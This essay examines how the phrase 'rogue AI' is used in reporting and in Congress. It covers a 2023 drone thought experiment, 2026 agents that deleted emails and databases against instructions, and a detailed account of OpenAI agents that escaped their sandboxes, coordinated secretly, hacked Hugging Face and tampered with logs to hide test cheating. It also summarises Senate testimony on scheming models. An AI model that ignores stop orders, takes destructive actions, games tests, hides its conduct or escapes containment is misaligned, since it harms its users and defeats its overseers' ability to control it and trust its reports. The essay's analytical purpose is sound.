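A few months later, reporters described a military drone that had turned on its operator. The story came from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. The society published a summary of the talk, which Willison (2023), a programmer, quoted on his blog on 1 June. According to the summary, a drone in "one simulated test" had the job of destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human gave the final permission for each strike. The summary said that training had taught the drone to prefer destroying the sites, and that it "attacked the operator in the simulation" because the operator's refusals kept it from doing so.

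*Skynet goes rogue*, on the Australian defence news site Defence Connect, reported this as a test in which an "AI drone attacks operator to achieve mission". The War Zone's *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full terminator in air force test* also alluded to the Terminator films. On 2 June the society added a notice to its website. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, the notice said that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that "the 'rogue AI drone simulation'" was a thought experiment from outside the military. Gizmodo quoted Hamilton as saying, "We've never run that experiment." He added that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

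Hamilton and the society deserve most of the blame, since reporters were repeating what a senior officer appeared to have said, but a call to the Air Force would probably have uncovered the mistake. Even before the correction, the summary described a simulation with a simulated operator, which the Defence Connect headline left out.

Hamilton's drone is a clearer case of misalignment than Tay or Sydney. It was very good at its task, nobody had asked it to attack its operator, and by attacking the person who could say no it was also trying to end human control. It would count as rogue even under the narrowest definition. A thought experiment like this is a good way to explain to an air force how a badly chosen reward might turn a human veto into an obstacle, but it is not evidence of how likely that is. People who read the headline and missed the correction would have believed that the US military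 had already seen it happen.

### Agents that acted against instructions

By early 2026 companies and individuals were giving AI agents access to their email, code and servers, and agents had begun to do damage. On 27 March *Fortune* published the opinion piece *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026). David Krueger is a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns to end the race to build superintelligence. He described three recent incidents and argued that one would be "a curiosity" but three in three weeks was "a pattern".

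The case of Summer Yue's emails fits the word "rogue" best. Yue, a safety director at Meta, had told her AI agent not to act without her approval. It began deleting her emails in bulk and ignored her repeated commands to stop, until she did what Krueger calls "the digital equivalent of pulling the plug". Like a rogue trader, the agent had orders and acted against them. This was a malfunction if a fault made the agent lose track of her instruction, and misalignment if it still had the instruction and deleted the emails anyway. Either way, Yue's loss of control was temporary, because she was able to shut the agent down.

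In another of Krueger's cases, a software engineer rejected code that an agent had submitted to his project, and the agent published an article attacking him. This was misalignment if the agent wrote the article unasked to pursue its goal, or misuse if its owner had told it to fight back. Krueger does not mention who ran the agent or what instructions it had.

In his remaining case, the least understood of the three, a Chinese agent reportedly diverted computing power from the system it ran on to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger writes that "we have no idea why", despite a confusing post from the researchers responsible. Because the cause is unknown, nobody can say which kind of harm this was, so the case is weak support for his claim that the debate over AIs turning against humans "can now be laid to rest". It much better supports his complaint about secrecy, since, as he points out, developers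 had no duty to report such incidents or let outsiders investigate. California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report of any of the three, since nobody was physically hurt.

Three incidents are also weak evidence of how often agents misbehave unless we know how many agents were running. Stories may have become more frequent because agents became less obedient, because far more people were using them, or because reporters started looking for such cases. Krueger's comparison of these cases with Sydney is stronger. In 2023 a chatbot could only write that it would hack or expose someone, whereas an agent with the right access could do it.

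Further on, Krueger writes that researchers at Anthropic "found AI systems were willing to kill to survive in testing". Although he includes the words "in testing", the sentence follows the real incidents and comes just before a warning about "a Terminator-style scenario with autonomous killer robots", so a hurried reader could easily mistake it for another incident. In a test of this kind, researchers invent a situation that gives a model the opportunity to do harm, then record what it does. No one is in danger. The result may be alarming evidence of how the model behaves under those conditions, but it does not belong in a count of incidents.

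A month after Krueger's article, an agent wiped the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, an essay for the consultancy SEIKOURI, that most headlines called it an AI gone rogue. The agent was a coding tool from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the software for trying out changes, when it hit a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token for the company's cloud provider, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume, apparently to fix the problem. The volume held the live customer database, and the backups were stored so close that they were deleted too. The deletion took about nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm it.

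PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them while competently trying to finish its job. That is misalignment on a small scale, much like the invented furniture shop whose agent deleted the customer records. The agent's disobedience explains why the deletion started, but the damage was so large because a token stored in a file could delete live data, the backups were in the wrong place, and the cloud provider did not ask for confirmation. An intruder or a tired employee with the same token could have done the same thing. Brinsa also notes that the token allowed what the rules prohibited, but his larger complaint is that the word "rogue" gives companies an excuse. Someone who read only the headlines would also have had little reason to check where their own backups were.

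The PocketOS agent also produced what Brinsa calls a written confession, a list of the principles it had violated, and Krueger reports that Yue's agent "later admitted" to breaking her instruction. These statements are poor evidence of why anything happened, because a language model asked to explain a mistake writes a plausible explanation in the same way that it writes everything else. The confession shows that the model could state the rule afterwards, but not that it was considering the rule when it deleted the files, much less that it felt guilty.

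### What researchers found when they counted news stories

Famous cases are a bad guide to coverage as a whole, because people remember them for being strange. Three studies covering thousands of articles show how much attention different harms received and how vaguely journalists described them, though none measures how often journalists use the word "rogue".

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. The articles cover the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. The researchers used software to label the "semantic frames" in the 49,120 sentences that mention AI. In linguistics, a semantic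 frame is a type of situation with set roles, a narrower idea than a political frame. For example, the word "warning" signals a warning frame, with a speaker and a topic.

The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warning frames became about three times as common relative to other frames. To identify the dangers, two people each read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before the launch and half from after.

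| Share of danger-related sentences | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the source of the danger, first reader | 35% | 64% |
| AI is the source of the danger, second reader | 31% | 67.5% |
| Threat is very broad or unspecified, first reader | 13% | 28% |
| Threat is very broad or unspecified, second reader | 16% | 30.5% |

Vague talk of AI's dangers roughly doubled as a share of these sentences. The share of sentences about a specific danger from AI also rose, from 22% to 36% by one reader's count and from 15% to 37% by the other's, assuming that all the vague threats are among the sentences in which AI is the source of danger. Ryazanov and colleagues name specific dangers, such as AI-assisted fraud and abuse, as the main reason for the increase, and vague threats as the next.

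The figures on vagueness are probably too high, because the study examined single sentences. If a journalist wrote that experts fear the risks of AI and explained which risks in the next paragraph, the first sentence would still count as unspecified. The study also cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, because the Sydney story and the pause letter both appeared in the second six months. The collection ended just before the drone story spread.

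The same study also measured anthropomorphism, which means describing machines as if they had human thoughts or wishes. The number of sentences that put AI in a role such as thinker or speaker rose from 190 to 1,011, but their share of all sentences about AI fell from 3.22% to 2.33%. The researchers suggest that the share fell because journalists had begun to mention AI in a wider range of contexts. The method is designed to detect descriptions of thinking and communicating, so it would probably not have counted a sentence like "the chatbot went rogue".

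The best source for comparing news coverage of bias and catastrophe is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise the negative effects of AI described in English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and sort them into categories. It found 16,312 articles from 27 countries that described some harm. Of these, 50.6% covered societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal risks and risks to people's rights. The legal and rights category includes discrimination and bias, which appeared in 13.0% of all the articles. Existential risks, a category that includes loss of control and misalignment as well as extinction, appeared in 7.24%.

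Coverage of bias was therefore nearly twice as common as coverage of existential risk, in a period that included the pause letter, the Senate hearings and the Bletchley summit. That makes it hard to argue that fear of catastrophe had taken over the news, though bias might have received even more attention without the coverage of existential risk. The numbers are also rough, because GPT-4o often chose different categories from the human readers used as a check. The researchers kept only the six of twelve categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases the humans had found. One of the dropped categories covered system failures and service disruptions, where a story like the PocketOS deletion would most naturally fit.

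The same researchers also compared American outlets by political leaning. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyses 12,385 articles from six countries. The articles come from the same period and news database as those in the other study, so the two studies do not confirm each other independently. This time the researchers used seven categories from a risk list compiled at MIT, and GPT-4o's choices matched the human readers' much better. The American part has 7,893 articles from 69 outlets, which the researchers sorted from left to right using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

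| Share of each group's articles that covered the risk | Left outlets | Right outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The discrimination figures are higher for right-leaning outlets than for left-leaning ones, which may surprise anyone who thinks of AI bias as a left-wing concern. The examples explain the difference. Outlets on the left reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested because of a face recognition match. Outlets on the right reported that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT's answers might be skewed against conservatives. Both groups were writing about unfair treatment by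 an AI system, but they had different victims in mind and would want different laws. The right-leaning stories help make sense of the British government's promise in 2025 that its institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The right-leaning group has only about 460 articles, so a few controversies such as the one over Gemini could have had a large effect on its figures.

Coverage in the category of system safety, failures and limitations split in a similar way. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable products, such as a ChatGPT with "crude guardrails" that users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets tended to write about AI that might annihilate humankind. The category appeared in 20.0% of the American articles, almost the same as discrimination and toxicity at 20.2%. That is far above the 7.24% for existential risk in the 27-country study, mainly because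 the category covers both weak safeguards and the end of humanity, as "malfunctions" did in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*.

A count of this kind would split the stories about rogue AI into different categories. The table lists the kind of harm in each story and the MIT category or categories that would probably apply. The collection ended in October 2024, so the categories given for the 2026 incidents are only an illustration.

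| Story | Kind of harm | Likely MIT category |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | misuse and malfunction, with bigoted output | discrimination and toxicity; malicious actors and misuse |
| Bing's Sydney, 2023 | malfunction, perhaps misalignment | system safety and failures; misinformation |
| Air Force drone, 2023 | misalignment, but imaginary | system safety and failures |
| Article attacking an engineer, 2026 | misalignment or misuse | system safety and failures, or malicious actors and misuse |
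| Summer Yue's emails, 2026 | malfunction or misalignment | system safety and failures |
| Cryptocurrency mining, 2026 | unknown | uncertain |
| PocketOS deletion, 2026 | misalignment, made worse by poor security | system safety and failures; perhaps privacy and security |

Software could search the news for "rogue" and sort the stories by harm, but it would need to check for corrections. Otherwise it would record an article like Defence Connect's as a report of a real test in which a drone attacked its operator.

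## The Hugging Face incident and the Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing of 2026

In July 2026, about three months after a coding agent wiped PocketOS's database, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to store and share code. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. By September, senators and reporters were calling the agents rogue, and on September 30 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing with "Rogue AI" in its title. Unlike the imaginary drone strike of 2023, this attack was real and recorded in detail, so what the agents did can be compared with how politicians interpreted it.

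### What the agents did

OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The company had been testing how well several of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 puzzles in which an agent must find a software flaw and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had set weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products to find out what the models were capable of. One research model, which the company never intended to release, caused most of the trouble.

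The first signs had appeared in May, during training. Agents that were supposed to work alone left notes for one another on an internal service for installing software, and some reached the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But when the service crashed in early July, the people responding did not know that agents had been using it as a message board. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had set up another one.

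Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. He testified that roughly 1,200 joined the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). So about 7% of all the agents took part in the attack, including, apparently, more than half of those on the board.

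The attack grew out of the agents' attempts to cheat on puzzles. Of the 898 puzzles, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the puzzles that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up on a puzzle, even one that looked impossible, and some began to search other companies' systems for solutions. Between 10 and 12 July they got into Hugging Face, using login details exposed online and previously unknown security flaws. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. They then returned to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster.

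Hugging Face announced a security breach on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not issue an alert until 19 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents the next day.

Most of the agents had obtained the right answers by cheating long before then. They kept going because they had read in the published version of the test that an answer counts only if the agent found it through the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not check for this, so the break-in did not improve any agent's score. Painter told the senators that the agents had spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of that effort.

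This was misalignment, because the agents competently pursued an aim that OpenAI had not given them. Some of them noted the discrepancy in their written reasoning. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". Another paused over the same problem, and a third then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The written reasoning is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession, because the models produced it before acting rather than when someone asked for an explanation. It shows that agents considered the limits of the task in deciding to attack.

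"Rogue", in the sense of a trader who disobeys an employer, therefore fits this case about as well as any in the phrase's history, though still imperfectly. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the model, and that the training had rewarded it. An agent that cheats because cheating raised its score is disobeying its instructions but doing what its training reinforced. People also made the attack easier by weakening the safeguards and failing to pass on what one team saw in May.

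Whether the incident was also a loss of control depends on the definition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places the summer's incidents at Level 2 of a scale for loss of control, because models broke through their boundaries and acted on real systems without authorisation. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition, under which control must be extremely costly or impossible to regain. The incident does not meet that definition, because OpenAI regained control soon after it noticed the problem.

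The break-in would not count as a loss-of-control incident under California's SB 53 either, because nobody died or was injured. The law's clause on deception is a closer match. That clause exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but ExploitGym tests hacking, so OpenAI could not easily have relied on the exemption. It could, however, have disputed that the agents' conduct showed an increased catastrophic risk.

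The record of the incident has gaps. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk carried out the outside investigation, published as METR's 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own network, so the public has to rely on the company for information about them.

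### How the word reached Congress

Congress was discussing the incident before "rogue" became the usual description of it. A week after OpenAI admitted its role, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told a hearing that one of the company's models had broken out of its sandbox and called this an "unprecedented security incident". In her next sentence she said that AI can design viruses, toxins and biological weapons. She had moved from misalignment to a concern that is mainly about misuse, without using the word "rogue" in either sentence.

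House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 23 questions to answer by an August deadline. Fifteen states told the company to preserve evidence, and 42 attorneys general opened a broader inquiry, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Other organisations described the same events differently. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaping their test environments. OpenAI called its models "misaligned" and the incident a "warning shot".

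The news media preferred "rogue". Fortune referred to "the rogue AI incident" in its report on OpenAI's findings, and five days later PBS News Hour broadcast *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026). Its guest was Gary Marcus, who had told senators in May 2023 that they had hardly discussed long-term risk. According to the programme's summary, Anthropic and Meta had had similar events, so "going rogue" had become the name of a type of incident.

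Senators began using the word in September. Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman on 9 September about evidence that the agents had hijacked public websites "to coordinate rogue operations". Here "rogue" meant unauthorised, much as it would in a letter about a spy agency. Most of the complaint was about OpenAI. Blumenthal was troubled by reports that it had restricted independent auditing and that its newest model was harder to audit and more prone to deception.

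Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had worked with Blumenthal on AI since 2023, opened an investigation of OpenAI at about the same time. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he called it "reckless" not to have taken more drastic action after researchers became aware that the agents had, in the outlet's words, "gone rogue". Fortune, however, reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. Both reports can be true, because staff had seen agents using the message board and the internet in May without understanding what it meant. "Gone rogue" might refer to that activity or to the hacking itself, and OpenAI would be much more to blame if it ignored an attack in progress than if it underestimated the importance of some odd notes.

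In the same letter, Hawley told Altman that three Anthropic researchers had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. CyberScoop reported that he used such warnings "to bolster his inquiry". A theft of data from a software platform is very far from the end of humanity, and linking the two requires arguing that future systems will behave in the same way with far greater abilities. That argument is reasonable to have, but the July attack establishes only its first step.

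Others thought Congress needed better investigators more than better terminology. In an article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, two experts pointed out that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to examine the technical facts, and that everyone who had examined them did so with OpenAI's consent. They wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents, which they compared to plane crashes. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law institute in New York, published advice to Congress the day before the hearing. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) names the agents as the threat in its title but urges the government to "evaluate systemic failures" around them, with a view to meaningful regulation.

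### Who said what on 30 September

Hawley held the hearing in the subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, which he chairs. The committee listed its full title as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". "AI agent attacks" could mean attacks that agents carry out on their own, as in July, or attacks that people carry out with an agent's help. The five witnesses talked about both.

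Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation arrived the Friday before the Wednesday hearing.

| Speaker | Main subject | Kind of harm | Remedy proposed or discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Painter, METR | agents that cheated, hid it and hacked | misalignment | more public disclosure of abilities and incidents |
| Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research | models that deceive their developers | misalignment | independent evaluators inside AI companies |
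| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI systems that build their successors | misalignment, loss of control | incident logs; less computing power for automating research |
| Kurt Gaudette, Dragos | an attacker's use of AI against a water utility | misuse | better sharing of information about threats |
| Paul Ohm, Georgetown University | gaps in the law on cyberattacks | any of these, if an agent did the damage | strict liability; a right for victims to sue |
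| Josh Hawley, Republican | companies that avoid responsibility | misalignment and misuse | civil and criminal liability |
| Andy Kim, Democrat | incidents that nobody reports | mainly misalignment | rules in place of voluntary promises |
| Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | testing of advanced systems | several | his risk evaluation bill with Hawley |
| Ashley Moody, Republican | fraud and harm to children | misuse, perhaps malfunction | transparency and incident reporting |
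| Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, Republicans | competition with China | none of the five | continued development |
| Gary Peters, Democrat | the cost of slowing down alone | none of the five | none reported |
| Ruben Gallego, Democrat | whether China would tolerate uncontrolled agents | loss of control | none reported |

Painter, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo all described systems that act against their developers' wishes and hide it. Painter was the most cautious. The title of his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), does not use the word "rogue", and he says in the opening that it is critical for policymakers to have "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems have actually done.

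In a post that day, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), Hobbhahn thanked the senators for "taking the issue of rogue AI seriously", but he used a narrower term, "scheming", for what his company studies. A model is scheming when it knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals. Like Google DeepMind's researchers, he compared such a model to an untrustworthy insider. He told the senators that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test less informative.

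He also wanted developers to keep models' written reasoning readable to people. Gallego asked how long it would be before people could no longer clearly interpret it. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in text that was not entirely English and that they did not fully understand. Much of what is known about the agents' aims in the July incident comes from reading their written reasoning. If another swarm of agents attacked somebody without leaving legible reasoning, investigators would find it much harder to tell misalignment from malfunction.

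Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned partly because he doubted the company would behave responsibly, used "rogue" for misalignment without qualification. "There were multiple rogue swarms," he said, according to his published text, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026). He complained that METR had been able to investigate only one of them, for six days on OpenAI's premises. He compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park while being forbidden to ask about the other dinosaurs that got out.

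Most of his testimony was about what might come next. He guessed there was a 50% chance that by the end of 2028 AI companies would automate all AI research, with swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and people would rely on the AIs' own explanations of what they were doing. He estimated from recent figures that OpenAI and Anthropic spend about half their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested cutting that to about 10%. This would slow the automation of research and leave more capacity for safety work and for customers. The evidence from July supports his premise that agents sometimes pursue the wrong goal and hide it, but his dates are based on a forecast.

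Gaudette testified about a different kind of harm, in which an attacker used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system directed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's machinery and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed the default passwords on its equipment. Gaudette said that AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, though not necessarily creating new kinds of attack.

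The Monterrey attack was a real case similar to the invented one in which a gang cut off 40,000 homes. It was plainly misuse, because the AI did what the attacker wanted. Hobbhahn's independent evaluators, working inside an AI company to detect scheming, might have found nothing wrong with that AI. Gaudette's proposals, which include more help for small utilities that lack the staff and money to monitor their networks, would not make OpenAI's agents more honest.

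Still, there was a case for hearing the two men together. The agents in July also got in partly through login details somebody had left exposed, and a utility needs good passwords whether a criminal or a runaway agent is trying to guess them. Who or what is attacking may not matter much to people who defend networks, but it matters to people who want to prevent attacks at their source, because they have to choose between catching criminals and changing how companies train their models.

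### Liability and China

Hawley had little interest in the agents' motives. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said, and a company should be responsible if it recklessly makes a product that crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he mocked executives who announce that "our product is out of control" and then immediately say they are not responsible for it. Hawley treated "out of control" as an excuse, whereas Blumenthal had used the phrase in July 2023 to describe a frightening machine.

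He also told the hearing that he was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction, and that the rise in cyberattacks worried him deeply. This position was more modest than the one in his letter to Altman three weeks earlier.

Ohm said that negligence law, product liability and rules against unfair business practices already gave victims some ways to seek compensation, but that a clearer law would be better than "a lot of confusing case law". He suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, so that victims could sue the developers and users of an agent that attacks them. He also asked for strict liability where an agent causes serious injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so that victims would not have to prove that the company was careless.

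The strict liability proposal would probably not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody was hurt and a platform for sharing code is probably not critical infrastructure. The company would instead have needed the proposed new right to sue, and would have had to show what the attack cost it.

Scott, Ernst and Peters warned against falling behind China, and Peters described policymakers as caught "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego doubted the premise, asking why China's government, which has severely restricted the internet and social media, would let "AI rogue agents" run out of control in its own economy.

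The answer depends on which harm "rogue" refers to. A rival government might well welcome a system that helps its own hackers, so the race with China is a serious objection to American limits on hacking ability. That government would have much less reason to welcome a system that ignores its orders. If senators are discussing misalignment, both countries stand to gain from the same safeguards, and Gallego's point is good. The senators could have argued more usefully if they had first agreed on which harm they meant.

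### Whether bias came up

Press coverage of the hearing includes no exchange about bias or discrimination, and Kokotajlo mentioned neither in his opening statement. The closest the hearing came was Blumenthal's support for the risk evaluation bill, which lists the erosion of civil liberties among many adverse incidents. Ohm also asked for a comprehensive privacy law, which might limit some of the data that biased systems depend on.

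The hearing's subject and witnesses probably explain why bias got so little attention better than the word "rogue" does. A subcommittee responsible for disasters had called the hearing to discuss cyberattacks, two months after a large one, and had invited three specialists in misaligned or advanced AI, one in industrial security and one in technology law. The same witnesses at a hearing called "Securing Federal Networks" would almost certainly have said as little about biased lending programs. Bias also hardly came up in the first part of the September 2024 hearing, although nobody said "rogue" in that part and one of the witnesses had helped invent model cards.

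The hearing's title did not limit every senator to asking about runaway machines. Moody asked about fraud and children because she cared about those subjects, but apparently no senator in the room cared about bias.

### What followed by December

The day before the hearing, the heads of leading AI companies visited the White House and signed a commitment to certain safety practices. President Trump called it "morally binding". Kim told the hearing of a growing understanding that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

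On 1 October, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, presented the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under civil and criminal law. Hawley had said beforehand that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, and that criminal penalties for hacking would apply to companies or to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

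The bill therefore covers both misuse and misalignment, but it sorts cases by which person was at fault. The Monterrey attacker would be liable as a user, and OpenAI might be liable as a developer if a court found its design reckless. No one would have to prove what an agent intended, which was Ohm's worry about the existing law, but a prosecutor would have to prove facts about people, such as how much OpenAI's staff understood in May.

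Reporters disagreed about how strict the bill's sponsor wanted to be. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, wrote that Hawley was pushing for "strict developer liability", whereas a recklessness test is much more lenient toward developers. OpenAI could answer a charge of recklessness by saying that the team that saw the message board did not grasp its significance, but that answer would make no difference under strict liability. Under either standard, the bill is about hacking, so it would not help someone denied a loan by a biased program.

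Some Democrats had broader plans. In October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" risks. If the draft covers harm in general, it could help a victim of bias more than anything proposed at the "Rogue AI" hearing.

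Roll Call reported that by the time of the hearing, AI companies had also disclosed several cases in which their models hacked other systems, including government websites. OpenAI said it was building more isolated sandboxes and restricting its models' internet access.

In one of the cases the Institute for Security and Technology included, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude used social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) during a hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had permitted. Calling both this and the July attack "rogue" hides the fact that somebody had agreed to the British test, though not to what the agent did in it, whereas nobody had agreed to any attack on Hugging Face.

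The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice already lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess, so the Commission doesn't need the word "rogue". But the act may not apply to the July incident, the most serious known case of misaligned agents, because it exempts research, testing and development on models that have not reached the market. A company could argue that this exemption covers a model it is still evaluating.

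Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Hawley will then lose his chairmanship, and Democratic leaders will decide whether his bill with Murphy gets a vote.

### The incident and the word

The attack itself explains most of the political response. The questions from Casar's group, the states' demands for evidence and Cantwell's remarks all came within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, while officials and researchers were still using different terms. Congress would probably question any company that admitted its software had broken into another company, whatever people called the software. Axios reported that Hawley's investigation was also a response to OpenAI's own findings about the attack.

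"Rogue AI" had also been used in Congress for years. Bengio used the phrase in the Senate in July 2023. thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* records that at a 2025 House hearing on competition with China, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army". But the phrase did not produce the kind of pressure seen in the summer of 2026 until a company had confirmed an attack, with dates and a victim.

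Smaller effects of the hearing's title, "Rogue AI", are harder to rule out. It may have attracted more reporters, several of whom used "rogue" in their headlines. It may also have made it seem natural to seat an expert on water utilities beside two experts on deceptive models. It probably made the discussion a little less exact. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* summed up the senators' aim as liability "for the misuse of these systems", which would give companies more reason to combat attacks by "rogue AI agents". Nobody had misused the systems in the July attack, unless OpenAI's own testing counts as misuse, but a reader of that summary could easily suppose that criminals were responsible.

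The word "rogue" did not shift blame from the company to the machine, though that might have seemed its most likely effect. Hawley, who put "Rogue AI" in the hearing's title, insisted throughout that the makers were responsible. Blumenthal wrote of rogue operations and asked about audits. Both senators knew which company had run the agents because OpenAI had said so and published a report. If a developer stayed silent and the public knew only that an AI had attacked somebody, the word might do more to obscure who was at fault.

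## The dispute over whether AI can "go rogue" and who is responsible

While senators were preparing a hearing on "Rogue AI", critics were trying to retire the phrase. Between late August and late October 2026, they objected that it implies machines have minds, that the idea behind it contradicts itself, and that it excuses the companies that build the machines. A reader can accept any one of these objections and reject the others. They all concern misalignment, mostly in the July attack on Hugging Face, rather than criminals' use of AI. The objection about companies matters most in practice, because regulators and courts were starting to decide whom to hold responsible for the attack.

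### Whether the word implies a mind

On 23 September the editors of the *AP Stylebook*, the Associated Press's usage guide, posted a reminder to journalists: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." They advised against language that gives AI systems human characteristics. AP published its first chapter on AI in August 2023 (Fortune, 2023), and the guidance announced in Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* already warned against attributing human characteristics to AI or using gendered pronouns for it.

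This time people at AI companies objected, and Landymore (2026) collected their replies in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that AIs "clearly think and understand", and that a definition of thinking is flawed if it excludes something that can solve a famous mathematical problem on its own. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, wrote that "we routinely use mentalistic language without literal commitment", and pointed out that an AP film review had described Optimus Prime, the robot in *Transformers*, as mourning and loving.

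All three work for companies whose products seem more impressive if they can think. But Shevlin's point holds even if no machine has a mind, because people say a car "doesn't want to start" without believing it has wishes.

AP's two sentences don't mention the word "rogue", but Anika Collier Navaroli applied them to that word a month later in *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, in Columbia Journalism Review. She describes a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering from an earlier holiday that the password was just a surname and a room number. She asks whether this young agent had escaped containment or become superintelligent, and answers that the child was just motivated and good at spotting patterns.

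The story shows how "escaped containment" can be an exaggeration, but it doesn't support the claim about minds, because a child has a mind. The phrase sounds absurd in the hotel because nobody had told the child to stay offline. If the adults had locked the iPad, and the child had got round the lock and deleted the browsing history, they would say without exaggeration that the child had disobeyed them. The agents in July were closer to this second case, because they broke out of a closed test and interfered with logs to hide their cheating.

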